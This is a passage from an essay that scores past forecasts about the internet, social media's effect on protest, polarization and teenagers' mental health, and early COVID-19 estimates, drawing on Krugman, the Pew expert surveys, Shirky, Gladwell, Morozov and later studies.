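The economist Paul Krugman (1998) made a similarly famous prediction in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, published in the technology magazine *The Red Herring* in June 1998. He argued that technology usually disappoints. His evidence was *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurist Herman Kahn listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. By Krugman's count, only about a third had arrived.

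This was a sensible use of a base rate, but he also noted that Kahn's successes were mainly in information processing. Kahn had been too hopeful about undersea cities and new power sources, yet had correctly foreseen home computers that people would use to search databases and communicate. The predictions most relevant to the internet were therefore a reason to expect more from it.

Krugman ended the article with six predictions. Econlib (2010), an economics website, judged that most had failed and only one, a rise in raw-material prices, had come true.

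| Krugman's prediction in 1998 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Productivity will drop sharply this year. | Productivity growth stayed strong. |
| Inflation will probably exceed 3% in 1999, and could easily top 4%. | Prices rose by between 2% and 3%. |
| American triumphalism will evaporate within two or three years. | The 2000 stock market crash dented the mood, but the claim is too vague to score. |
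| Internet growth will slow drastically, and by 2005 its economic impact will look no greater than the fax machine's. | Growth continued, and the economic comparison looked wrong by 2005. |
| Jobs for IT specialists will fall, and "information economy" will sound silly in ten years. | Jobs fell after the crash but recovered, and people still used the phrase. |
| A raw-material crunch will come within 20 years. | Oil and food prices surged in 2007 and 2008. |

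Krugman expected the internet's growth to slow because, he argued, most people have nothing to say to each other. He saw this as a flaw in Metcalfe's law, which states that the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of its membership.

That may be true of most pairs, but it isn't a reason for growth to stop. A network of a million people has about 500 billion possible pairs. If each person wants to talk to 50 others, only 25 million pairs matter, or one in 20,000. Everyone still has good reason to join, even though almost all of the possible connections are worthless. According to Tait, the number of internet users rose from 738 million in 2000 to 3.2 billion in 2015.

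The economic half of the prediction is harder to judge. The fact-checking site Snopes quotes an argument that Google, Amazon and Facebook were together worth more than $700 billion, which exceeded the yearly output of all but eighteen countries. This comparison is weak evidence of the internet's effect on the economy, because a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, while the output figures cover only one.

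Productivity is a better test. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by nearly 3% a year until 2004, before slowing again. Economists credit computers and software with much of the boom, though the internet's part is hard to isolate. Krugman's prediction therefore looked especially poor in 2005, the year he had chosen, and somewhat better afterwards. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* gives him zero for his claim that people have nothing to say, but finds the economic claim more interesting. Nobody can say exactly how wrong he was, because there is no agreed figure for the fax machine's impact.

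Krugman has conceded both points. Econlib (2014) quotes him saying that he had been skeptical about a productivity boom and admitting, "I was wrong, OK?" He changed his account of where the fax machine line came from. In 2013 he said it came from a playful piece for the *New York Times Magazine*, written as if from the year 2098. Snopes found that the piece dated from 1996 and did not contain the line. He then told the site that he could not remember writing the *Red Herring* article and must have confused the two. He said he had been trying to be provocative and "got it wrong".

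### Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte

The optimists have a better reputation, partly because people remember their successes. Tolomia, in *25 technology predictions from 30 years ago and how accurate they were*, credits Gates with describing a modern smartphone in 1995. He predicted that people would carry a small networked computer in their pockets and use it to read messages, find their way and look at photographs. All of that came true, though most people didn't own such a phone until more than a decade later.

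Gates was less accurate about how it would feel to use the network. In *The Road Ahead* (1995) he wrote that people would search for online groups that interested them, and would be no more overwhelmed by the choice than they were by the telephone system. People do find groups that way, but online services also compete for their users' attention all day, which the telephone system did not do.

Negroponte was right that people would buy books and newspapers over the internet, though "soon" was too early for electronic books, which few people bought before Amazon released the Kindle in 2007. He also predicted a "Daily Me", a newspaper that software would assemble to suit each reader. Tolomia sees it in today's social media feeds. The technology is similar, but Negroponte imagined a service built around readers' interests, whereas companies now design many feeds to keep people looking at advertisements.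 His forecasts about clothing were more mixed. Elon University's *The Top 20 Edgy/Incisive Internet Quotes of 1990-1995* includes his predictions that jewelry would carry audio messages, which wireless earbuds roughly fulfill, and that shoes would get the day's news from the carpet and send it to their owner's glasses.

Many optimists, like the television executives they looked down on, had also hardly considered that ordinary users would make most of the material on the internet. Kelly (2010), who had edited the technology magazine *Wired*, reread its early issues and was surprised to find promises of 5,000 channels of expensive professional programming, along with virtual reality. Kapor had seen the possibility of user-made material, and so had Stoll, who complained that every voice could now be heard and that few people would listen.

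### Capability, timing, adoption and social effects

The commentators did best at predicting what the technology would be able to do. Dertouzos, Gates and Negroponte all described capabilities that later became ordinary. The skeptics' worst mistakes were about faults that someone could make money by fixing, such as heavy laptops, unsafe payments and crowded networks. Stoll's complaint that the internet lacked editors held up better, because faster computers do not make people check what they publish.

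Predictions about timing did much worse than predictions about capability. Gilmore was about eighteen years early, and events had contradicted Metcalfe and Krugman by the dates they chose. Many of the capability predictions had no deadline, so they look a little better than they should. Dertouzos's prediction about working from home, for example, had almost thirty years to come true. Later surveys that asked experts about life in 2020 avoided this problem by giving everyone the same date.

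The moderate forecasts about adoption held up best. Gilder expected commuting to become unnecessary, and Stoll expected newspapers and salespeople to keep their roles. Only part of shopping and office work moved online, much as Sherman and Crisci had suggested. Their predictions were less exciting, which may be why few people quote them.

Social effects were the hardest to predict, and those predictions are still the hardest to score. RAND's researchers expected connectivity to help democracy, and Stoll expected it to isolate people, but both effects seem to depend on who uses the network and why. Unlike the commentators, the Carnegie Mellon researchers had usage records and repeated surveys, but their first finding held up for only about three years.

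## Expert surveys of 2005 to 2011 on digital life in 2020

Between 2005 and 2011, the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, and Elon University ran four surveys that each asked hundreds of people the same questions about 2020, whereas the commentators of the 1990s had chosen their own subjects and often gave no date. The organizers returned to eight of the topics in 2020. In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) compared the old votes with what had happened and interviewed nine of the original respondents. They concluded that many forecasts were "on the mark". The votes were less accurate than that suggests, partly because many of the questions had no clear answer.

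### How the surveys worked

The organizers first invited people whose predictions they had collected for the database of 1990 to 1995, then members of groups such as the Internet Society, and asked respondents to suggest others. Anderson and Rainie (2006), in *The Future of the Internet II*, report 742 respondents in the first round, more than half of whom had been online since before 1993. The later rounds drew 1,196, 895 and 1,021 people. Some took part more than once, but the group changed each time, so a change in the votes between rounds may only reflect who replied. Because respondents chose whether to answer, the votes also can't show what experts in general believed. Enthusiasts were probably overrepresented. Anderson and Rainie (2010), in *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future*, call their respondents "largely pro-technology".

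Participants accepted or rejected a description of 2020 in the first two rounds and chose between opposite descriptions in the last two. Most descriptions made several claims at once, because the organizers wanted to provoke discussion and cared more about the written comments than the votes. Anderson and Rainie warned participants that some choices "may be impossible to decide" (*The Future of the Internet*, 2010). Many participants wrote that they expected a bit of both outcomes, or one that wasn't listed.

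Such votes are hard to score because the share of people who agree with a statement is not the probability they give it. If 81% agree, all of them might think the statement only slightly more likely than not. Scoring is even harder when a statement combines several claims. If it makes four independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. A careful respondent should then reject the statement even though each claim is likely.

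### How the eight topics turned out

The verdicts below apply to the option most respondents chose and are based on the evidence available in 2020. In their opening summary, Vogels and colleagues give the wrong years for the questions about English and institutions, so the years here come from the original reports.

| Scenario for 2020 | Vote | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet has made people smarter (2009–10). | 81% agreed | Cannot be scored | Researchers have no agreed measure, and the evidence points both ways. |
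| Social tolerance has advanced, largely thanks to the internet (2007–08). | 56% disagreed | Held | Acceptance of gay people grew in many countries, but there was no general fall in bigotry that anyone could credit to the internet. |
| Western technology firms face penalties if they help autocrats block protesters (2011). | 51% agreed | Failed | No general system of penalties emerged, and some firms helped governments censor critics. |
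| The world has become one big online space, and English displaces some languages (2005–06). | 57% disagreed | Held | Other large languages flourished online, though English was still the most common. |
| Virtual and augmented reality are part of everyday life (2005–06 and 2007–08). | 56% and 55% agreed | Failed | Most people used neither regularly. |
| Work and private life blend, "and that's OK" (2007–08). | 56% agreed | Mixed | Blending became common, but people disagree about whether it did them good. |
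| Mobile access is available to anyone, anywhere, at extremely low cost (2005–06). | 56% agreed | Mixed | Fast enough networks covered 93% of people, but only about 54% used the internet, and some paid a great deal for it. |
| Online cooperation has made institutions much more efficient and responsive (2009–10). | 72% agreed | Cannot be scored | The statement covers governments, businesses and charities together, with no measure for any of them. |

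The only two majorities that clearly held up had both rejected a scenario. Rejecting a long scenario is safer than accepting it, because the scenario fails if any important part of it fails, so this result doesn't show that pessimists are better judges.

These eight topics also can't give a success rate, because the organizers picked them from 33 questions after the outcomes were known. They left out some of the best results. Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet* (2008) shows that 77% of experts expected the mobile phone to become the main way people go online, and 78% expected engineers to improve the existing internet rather than replace it. Both predictions were largely right. Another omitted scenario combined talking to computers, which became common, with typing on projected keyboards, which did not.

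The vote on technology firms was the closest of the eight. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Corporate Responsibility* gives the split as 51% to 39%, although the 2020 review gives the losing side 34%. The vote may not reflect what people expected, because many who chose the hopeful option described it as a hope, and a significant number said they expected the opposite. Neither scenario came true. Microsoft researcher danah boyd came closer in a written comment. She expected companies to cooperate with some governments and not others, and to say they were protecting citizens while making "countless concessions".

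Respondents were hardly more certain about institutions, despite the 72% vote. Anderson and Rainie found that almost everyone who commented had doubts about how far or how fast change would come. Stephen Downes, of Canada's National Research Council, more boldly wrote that by 2020 people would clearly be governing and educating themselves without waiting for institutions. In 2020, he thought this was another ten years away.

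Forecasters also had trouble with the timing of technological change. The French consultant Louis Naugès correctly expected mobile internet to dominate, but he also expected most mobile networks to offer at least one gigabit per second everywhere by 2020, which was far too optimistic. Susan Mernit, a technology executive, correctly doubted that virtual worlds would spread so quickly. She based her doubt on how people live rather than on what the equipment could do, saying that virtual worlds appealed to "the geeks and the gamers" and that many Americans had less free time.

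### Nicholas Carr, Jamais Cascio and emotion

The most lopsided vote of the eight was based on a dispute in *The Atlantic*. In "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" (2008), the writer Nicholas Carr argued that searching and skimming online were weakening his ability to concentrate. The futurist Jamais Cascio replied a year later that people were developing "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve new problems without relying on what they already know. The organizers asked respondents to choose between two statements. In one, the internet had made people smarter, they made better choices and "Nicholas Carr was wrong". In the other, it had not enhanced intelligence, might even be lowering IQs, and Carr was right.

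Of the 371 longtime experts, 81% chose the first option, as did 76% of all respondents. Carr chose the option that supported his own view, but wrote that average IQ scores would not capture the effect, a shift from contemplative thinking toward a more "utilitarian" kind. Downes expected people to get worse at memorizing facts and better at evaluating them, a view that could reasonably have led to either vote.

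By 2020, Carr and Cascio could each point to some supporting research. Vogels and colleagues cite a 2019 overview of research that found signs of harm to attention, as Carr had feared, but also supported Cascio's view that the internet lets people go beyond what they have learned. Carr cited experiments in which having a phone nearby reduced people's working memory. Later attempts to repeat those experiments have had mixed results.

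Cascio, however, thought the argument had overlooked the internet's effect on emotion, which he told the interviewers he had "entirely missed" himself. He and other futurists had seen the internet as a technology of the mind, and had taken "mind" to mean intelligence. They thought of it mainly as a source of information, but people increasingly used it to interact with each other. Looking things up may leave less time for deep thought, he said, but social media constantly interrupts people with messages that provoke strong reactions. He was unsure whether the internet was making people stupid, but said it "certainly seems to be making us angry".

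Experts could have noticed this in 2009. Facebook already had about 350 million users, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers had found in the 1990s that families used the internet heavily for communication. At least one respondent, Larry Press of California State University, suspected that changes in emotion and personality would be more marked than changes in intelligence. But his remark was one sentence among hundreds of comments, and the survey question didn't offer that view as an answer.

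The organizers did ask about relationships separately. In *The future of social relations*, Anderson and Rainie report that experts expected the social benefits of the internet to far outweigh the harms over the following decade. In 2011, respondents to a Pew Research Center survey predicted that constant connection would make young people impatient and eager for instant gratification. That prediction is somewhat at odds with the earlier vote that the internet would help people make better choices, though the questions and many of the respondents were different.

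### Christine Boese on polarization

Christine Boese, a digital strategist, had studied hostile arguments in online groups for a doctorate she finished in 1998. Ten years later, she told the organizers that the internet was producing "greater polarization of extremes, and less of the middle". She thought people with extreme views found more support online than in person. Like-minded people would gather in a group, gain confidence, go out to argue with opponents and return, becoming more extreme each time.

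Boese was very confident of this at the time, but she told the interviewers in 2020 that events had still "GREATLY surprised" her. By her own account she was right about the direction of change, but she had not foreseen the power of personalized feeds, in which software chooses what each user sees. She had also thought that this kind of hostility needed the distance of a screen, because manners restrain people who meet face to face. She now believes that it spread into ordinary life, and she blames cable news as well as social media. How much social media itself contributed to political division is harder to judge, but researchers have since tested it directly.

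She also pointed out that tolerance had grown in some respects, citing the rapid acceptance of gay marriage in the United States. Respondents who expected people to become more accepting of some groups and more hostile to others could not express that in a single vote on whether "social tolerance" would advance.

### David Clark on languages

David Clark of MIT, who helped build the internet, made one of the best predictions in the surveys. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* records his first-round answer that English would be the common language, but that the use of local languages would surge and many people would use only their own language online. He also expected more translation for simple purposes. Google launched its translation service a few weeks after the survey closed.

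Clark explained his reasoning in 2020. He said it was easier for 1,000 entrepreneurs to translate a web page into Chinese than for a billion Chinese people to learn English. Once the internet reached most of a country's population, anyone who wanted to deal with them would have to use their language. He added that people would resist the dilution of their own culture. His argument did not depend on the quality of translation software in 2006.

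Jim Warren, a technology writer, instead expected English to keep its lead because most of the world's keyboards had English letters. But Chinese speakers can type phonetically on the same keyboards, and software companies had good reason to make this easy. Warren made the same mistake about keyboards that Clifford Stoll made about online payments.

Clark gave the argument about costs fourteen years after his prediction, so he may have made his earlier thinking tidier than it was, but the prediction itself is dated and specific. The 2020 review reports that 61% of websites were in English and, by one estimate, only slightly over 1% were in Chinese, although about a fifth of internet users spoke Chinese. These figures don't refute the prediction, because Clark's claim was about what language people would use, and counting websites misses the many Chinese users who spend their time inside apps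 such as WeChat.

### "And that's OK"

The question about work combined a prediction with a value judgment. It described a 2020 in which office workers in rich countries had "willingly eliminated" the boundary between work and personal time, and called this a "net-positive for people". Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet III* (2008) reports that 56% of the experts agreed with the statement as a whole, but notes that many respondents accepted everything except the claim that the change would be good for people. Most of those who commented worried about problems such as stress, surveillance by employers or damage to family life.

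The 56% figure doesn't show how many people believed either half of the statement. It would be a minimum for each half if people had agreed only when they accepted both, but the comments suggest that not everyone voted that way. Some seem to have voted on the facts despite disliking the value judgment, while others may have rejected the statement because of it.

Vogels and colleagues call the prediction "indisputably true" because COVID-19 had forced many Americans to work from home. This evidence supports only part of the prediction's factual half. People whose offices closed did not willingly give up the boundary between work and home life, and people can work at home and still keep strict hours.

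Researchers can partly test the value judgment by measuring stress, sleep and time with family, and by asking workers whether they like the arrangement. But calling it a net benefit also requires weighing flexibility against the loss of undisturbed evenings, and two people with the same data may weigh them differently. The organizers could have asked separately how many employees would answer messages in the evening and how many of those would prefer not to. The answers would still reflect values, but those of the workers, which a later survey could check.

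Some comments were easier to judge than the vote. Rollie Cole, of the Sagamore Institute for Policy Research, thought a backlash might lead to regulations on "no-employer-contact" hours. France introduced a legal right to disconnect from work in 2017, and Australia did so in 2024.

### Evidence since 2020

Later evidence changes how two of the eight verdicts look but reverses none of them. About three-quarters of people worldwide were online by 2025, up from just over half in 2019. The respondents who expected cheap mobile access for everyone now look more early than wrong, although more than two billion people were still offline.

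The claim about work looks weaker now than it did during the pandemic. Americans did roughly 60% of their paid workdays at home in the spring of 2020, but only about a quarter in 2025. That is still several times the 2019 share, so part of the increase lasted, but a reviewer who judged the claim in 2020 was relying on figures that the emergency had temporarily raised.

Virtual reality has still not become mainstream, despite more time and far more money. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 to show its commitment to virtual worlds and spent tens of billions of dollars on them. In January 2026 it cut about a tenth of the staff in the division responsible. Relations between technology firms and governments also remain as mixed as boyd expected. In February 2025 the British government had demanded access to encrypted data, and Apple declined to build a way in but withdrew its strongest protection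 for online backups from users in Britain.

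## Early social media and politics

While experts were filling in the surveys about 2020, three writers were arguing about how social media would affect politics. Twitter launched in 2006, Facebook opened to the general public the same year, and by 2009 protesters in Moldova and Iran were using such sites against their governments. Clay Shirky, who taught new media at New York University, thought cheap communication would help protesters. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell doubted it would matter much in a dangerous struggle. Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus, warned that dictators would use the same tools. All three published their views before and after Egyptians forced out President Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, and researchers have since tested several of their claims.

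### Clay Shirky and Evgeny Morozov

Shirky's *Here Comes Everybody* (2008) borrowed an idea from Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist who had studied the 1989 protests in Leipzig, East Germany. When a few people protest and the state does little, more cautious people learn that protesting is safer than they thought. Some join the next protest, and its size persuades others. Social scientists call this an information cascade. Shirky argued that social media would strengthen such cascades because people could quickly see who was protesting and how the police had reacted. During the Iranian protests of June 2009, he tweeted that Tehran "feels like Leipzig 1989" (quoted in Morozov's *Iran*, 2009), but the Iranian government crushed the protests.

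Morozov (2009), in *How dictators watch us on the web*, answered Shirky with an example from Belarus. After a disputed election in 2006, young people there used a blogging site to arrange flash mobs, where they did something harmless in public, such as eating ice cream. The police read the same announcements, sometimes arrived first, and photographed everyone. Soon only committed activists came, and potential recruits, according to Morozov, became more reluctant to take sides.

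Morozov also argued that governments could plant their own commentators in online discussions, and that most people with an open internet would choose entertainment over politics. He accepted that technology "reduces the marginal cost of protest", but thought that governments and extremists might gain more from it than democrats.

In *The net advantage*, Shirky conceded that he had described how protesters coordinate but not how states fight back, writing "I stand corrected." But he still expected online tools to give protesters an overall advantage in some countries. Morozov replied in Prospect that protests are rare under authoritarian governments, so the internet's effects between protests often matter more.

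### Malcolm Gladwell and weak ties

Gladwell joined the argument in *The New Yorker* in October 2010. The Wilson Quarterly's *Tweeting Toward Freedom?* (2011) summarizes his main example, the four black students who began a sit-in at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960. They were two pairs of roommates, and three had attended the same high school. Gladwell argued that people take such risks alongside close friends, whereas Facebook mostly connects people who barely know each other. He thought these weak ties were good for spreading ideas but rarely led anyone to risk a beating. He also thought online networks lacked the discipline and hierarchy a movement needs to win.

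Shirky (2011), in *The Political Power of Social Media*, called the point about weak commitment "correct but not central", because committed people could use the same tools. The essay appeared just before the Egyptian uprising and was much more cautious than his tweet about Tehran. He listed failed movements in Belarus, Iran and Thailand alongside the successes, and complained that both sides were trading anecdotes. He expected the main benefits to come from stronger civil society, over "years and decades rather than weeks or months". He also predicted that shutting networks down would hurt governments, because this harms the economy and angers people who had taken no interest in politics.

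### Before and after the Egyptian uprising

Large protests began in Egypt on January 25, 2011. The government cut off most internet access within three days, but the crowds grew, and Mubarak resigned on February 11. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour later argued that the shutdown had helped the protests spread, partly because people had to go outside to find out what was happening. That fits Shirky's prediction, although the protests were already growing before the shutdown.

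Gladwell responded during the protests. The Nation's *Malcolm Gladwell Surfaces to Knock Social Media in Egypt* quotes his view that the protesters' use of new media was "surely the least interesting fact about them", because people with a grievance will always find ways to communicate. In October he had argued that online ties were too weak for dangerous action, but now he argued that the choice of medium hardly mattered. The Nation objected that the surprise was that Egyptians had managed to organize, not that they disliked Mubarak.

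Shirky's views changed little. In an October 2011 discussion on Crooked Timber, he rejected labels such as "Twitter Revolution" but defended asking what the tools had made possible. He did not expect anyone to settle how important they had been.

In a new afterword to *The Net Delusion*, excerpted in Gizmodo's *Stop pretending that social media will democratize the world*, Morozov conceded that technology had played "an important mobilization role", but only because conditions were already favorable. He added that Mubarak might have survived by killing more people. Nobody can test that, but Morozov also raised a more testable question, whether such decentralized movements could compete once politics moved "from the streets to the polling booths".

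In Egypt, Islamist parties, some with decades of organizing behind them, won about 70% of the seats in the first parliament elected after the 2011 uprising, while the young activists' alliance won only a handful. The army removed the elected president in 2013 and has dominated the country since. Lynch (June 2011) had warned in *After Egypt* that the Arab uprisings might produce "newly-configured but fundamentally unchanged military regimes", which describes Egypt well. Tunisia remained a democracy for about ten years, until its president seized power in 2021.

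### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

A single uprising can't show what would have happened without social media. Russia offered a better test because its cities differed in both protests and social media use. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examined whether VK, the country's most popular social network, made protests more likely after a fraudulent parliamentary election in December 2011. People protested in 133 of the 625 cities studied. The economists couldn't simply compare cities with many and few VK users, because people who join social networks may also be more willing to protest.

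The researchers looked for a reason unrelated to politics that VK had caught on in some cities more than others. Pavel Durov had launched it in 2006 by inviting fellow students at Saint Petersburg State University, who spread it to friends and relatives at home. Most cities sent only a few students to the university, so chance helped decide how many were there at the same time as Durov. Cities that had sent more students of about Durov's age had more VK users in 2011, while those that had sent more students several years older or younger did not.

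A 10% larger group of students near Durov's age went with about 1.37% more VK users. The published estimates imply that it also raised the chance of a protest by about 0.63 percentage points. If the students affected protests only by spreading VK, dividing one figure by the other gives the effect of VK:

0.63 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.46 percentage points for each 1% more users.

By this estimate, 10% more VK users made a protest about 4.6 percentage points more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19%. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the figure of 1.37% is so small that any error in it greatly changes the estimate. A standard test of the link between students and VK users gave values of 10 to 12, just above the usual minimum of 10.

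VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested before the network existed, which suggests that cities with more VK use were not simply more rebellious. The researchers later found an error in two control variables and corrected it in an *Online Corrigendum* (2023). Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in a book chapter also called *Social Media and Protest Participation*, report that the results still hold.

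The evidence suggests that VK caused protests by helping people who were already angry to coordinate, rather than by spreading criticism of the government. Cities with more VK users gave the government more support in elections, and a few weeks before the protests their residents were less likely to say they would take part in one. In larger cities, protests were also smaller or rarer where users were split between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the election fraud on both. These results support Shirky's earlier claim that "access to information is far less important, politically, than access to conversation".

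They also count against Gladwell's claim that people will always find another way to communicate. But the protests did not remove the government, and Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in 2012. Durov left VK in 2014 after refusing to give the security services data on Ukrainian protesters, and allies of the Kremlin took control. Russian courts have since convicted people for their posts on VK, much as Morozov had feared.

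### Online members and stalled movements

Gladwell's original claim about weak ties held up better. One of his examples was Save Darfur, a Facebook group with more than a million members. The sociologist Kevin Lewis and two colleagues later examined the group's records and found that 99.8% of members had never donated through it and 72% had never recruited anyone.

People also use social media to talk to those they know well. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist, and Christopher Wilson surveyed about a thousand participants in the Tahrir Square protests in Cairo. Those who used social media for news and discussion of the protests were more likely to have come on the first day, when the danger was hardest to judge. Because the survey covered only protesters, it can't show how many social media users stayed at home.

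Tufekci was closer to Gladwell on whether such movements could win. During the Arab uprisings, she warned on her blog Technosociology that a leaderless network may not stay leaderless. People tend to follow those who already have many followers, so a few can become dominant without anyone choosing them. *This is the best piece I've seen* (Ferlazzo, 2014) quotes her later observation that "huge mobilizations of citizens inexplicably wither away" without changing policy.

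Her explanation is that organizing used to be slow. The leaders of the 1955–56 bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, had to run a carpool system for about a year, which gave them practice in making decisions and settling disputes. A movement that fills a square within days has had no such practice. When the government offers to negotiate or changes its tactics, nobody in the movement has the authority to respond.

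Tufekci relied mainly on interviews and on watching protests in places such as Cairo and Istanbul, so her work is better at explaining how movements stall than at showing how often they do. Counts by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth are consistent with Tufekci's account. About 65% of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow governments succeeded in the 1990s, compared with fewer than 34% of those since 2010. Over that period, governments also got better at defeating protests, so the decline may support Morozov's argument as much as Gladwell's.

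### Censorship and distraction in China

The best evidence for Morozov's claims comes from China. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors often left criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people together to act. In 2017, they used leaked emails from a local propaganda office to estimate that the government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. Most praised the country or changed the subject, and few argued with critics.

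The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested Morozov's claim about entertainment by giving university students in Beijing free software to bypass censorship. About half never used it, and almost none of the rest spent much time on foreign news. When they also paid some students to answer quizzes about such news, those students started reading it, kept reading after the payments stopped, and became more critical of the government. Morozov was right that access alone would change little, but the students' lack of interest was easier to overcome than he had implied.

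### From hope to alarm

The hopeful view of social media had powerful supporters. The US State Department asked Twitter to postpone maintenance during the Iranian protests, and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton made internet freedom a policy goal in 2010. Wael Ghonim, who ran a Facebook page that helped start the Egyptian protests, said in 2011 that anyone who wanted to liberate a people should give them the internet. In a 2015 talk, he said he had been wrong about this.

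Opinion in the United States turned sharply against social media after the 2016 election, when Russian agents used it to stir up voters. By 2020, 64% of Americans told pollsters that social media had a mostly negative effect on their country. Many experts had already doubted in 2007–08 that the internet would make people more tolerant, but many commentators later went further and blamed it for dividing whole societies.

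Research seemed to support these expert judgments. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) examined 496 articles. The articles appeared between 2001 and 2021 and covered ten political variables, according to the Hertie School's *Are digital media bad for democracy*. Digital media use was associated with greater political participation, especially in autocracies and new democracies, and with polarization, populism and distrust, especially in established democracies.

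Most of these articles reported correlations, which could arise because people who are already angry about politics spend more time online. Stephan Lewandowsky, a co-author of the review, nevertheless said in the University of Bristol's *New international study concludes digital media can fuel polarisation and populism* that social media use "causes increased polarisation" in mature democracies. Other researchers repeated the review with newer studies and found the same pattern. But Lisa Oswald, who co-led the original review, said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up* (2025) that researchers still urgently needed to find out "What causes what?"

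The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The participants' political views became 0.16 standard deviations less polarized, but their dislike of the other party did not clearly change. They also knew less about the news.

A larger team, including Allcott and researchers from Facebook's owner, Meta, repeated the experiment before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some received $150 to stay off their platform for six weeks, while the comparison group received $25 to stay off for one. Six weeks away mainly reduced political activity online and had almost no effect on polarization, turnout or belief that the election was legitimate. In related experiments lasting about three months, researchers changed what more than 20,000 users saw. Showing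 posts chronologically, or cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third, had no measurable effect on polarization either.

The alarm was therefore also a judgment made at the time, and these results weakened its strongest form. An earlier finding that polarization had grown most among older Americans, who used social media least, also weakened it. But someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among people who use it and hears politicians who tailor their messages to it. An experiment on individuals can't detect an effect that reaches everyone, whereas the VK study could because it compared whole cities. Meta had also taken emergency steps against misinformation around the election, so its usual feed may have been worse than the one in the experiments.

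More recent work on X, formerly Twitter, shows that feeds can have some effect on how users feel about the other party. During the 2024 campaign, researchers used a browser extension to change how many hostile political posts appeared in the feeds of about 1,250 users. After ten days, users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The change was small but quick, and nobody yet knows whether it would last or build up over years.

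### Harm to adolescents

Researchers agree even less about social media's effect on teenagers. In the United States, the share of high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause. Candice Odgers, also a psychologist, replied in a *Nature* review of the book that most studies find small or mixed associations and that teenagers who are already troubled may use social media more. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescent health across the population.

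Haidt's side can cite a study by Alexey Makarin, one of the economists who studied VK, and two colleagues. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived, compared with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. However, most of those students were adults, and the site was much simpler than it is today.

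Two large studies of younger people had conflicting results. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from age nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above their own average, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but higher symptoms did not predict more use. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and reported in early 2026 that heavier use did not predict more anxiety or depression the following year. Both studies relied on self-reported use, and neither assigned social media use at random.

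Experiments have not settled the question. In the 2020 study, leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.04, but every participant was an adult. Teenagers who quit alone may also miss out on friends' plans, a problem they could avoid if their whole class quit and made plans elsewhere. In January 2026, researchers announced a trial in Bradford, England, that would limit social media for whole school year groups at once, with about 4,000 pupils. This should be a much better test of Haidt's argument that the problem is collective.

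Australia acted before the question was settled. Since December 10, 2025, it has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Within about a month, platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts. The country has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of these accounts must have been duplicates or unused. Many children also kept their accounts or got around the age checks. The early figures don't measure whether children became happier. Even a later improvement would be hard to attribute to the law, because it took effect across the whole country at once, leaving no similar group of Australian children for comparison.

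### Which claims held up

Shirky and Morozov could both be right about how people use social media, because it can help protesters and governments at the same time. Claims about its overall effect on a society are much harder to judge.

| Claim | Verdict | Main condition or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Social media make protests larger and more likely (Shirky). | Survived | The best evidence comes from one country and one wave of protests. |
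| Social media will strengthen democracy over decades (Shirky). | Cannot yet be scored | Effects seem to differ between autocracies and established democracies. |
| Weak online ties rarely lead to costly action (Gladwell). | Survived under conditions | Close friends and committed activists use the same sites. |
| Networks without hierarchy struggle to win (Gladwell). | Survived under conditions | Such networks can still force out a ruler, as in Egypt, and governments' improved tactics may explain some failures. |
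| People with a grievance will always find ways to communicate, so the medium matters little (Gladwell). | Failed | VK affected where Russians protested. |
| Governments will use social media for surveillance and propaganda (Morozov). | Survived | How well this works varies by country. |
| Open access alone will not make people political (Morozov). | Survived under conditions | Beijing students read foreign news once they had a reason to try it. |
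| Social media are a main cause of polarization (many commentators after 2016). | Weakened | Short experiments on individuals can miss slow or society-wide effects. |
| Social media are a major cause of worse adolescent mental health (Haidt). | Cannot yet be scored | Good studies conflict, and few test whole groups of teenagers. |

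## Early estimates of the size and deadliness of COVID-19

Anyone who forecast in April 2020 how many people would die of COVID-19 that year could check the answer nine months later, while researchers still disagree about what social media did to politics and to teenagers. Two teams collected such forecasts from groups of experts in the first months of the pandemic, and individual scientists published others that people still dispute. Some of these judgments cannot be compared with a count, because nobody counted every infection or can count the deaths that a different policy would have prevented. Assessing those judgments requires further models.

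### British experts and the public in April 2020

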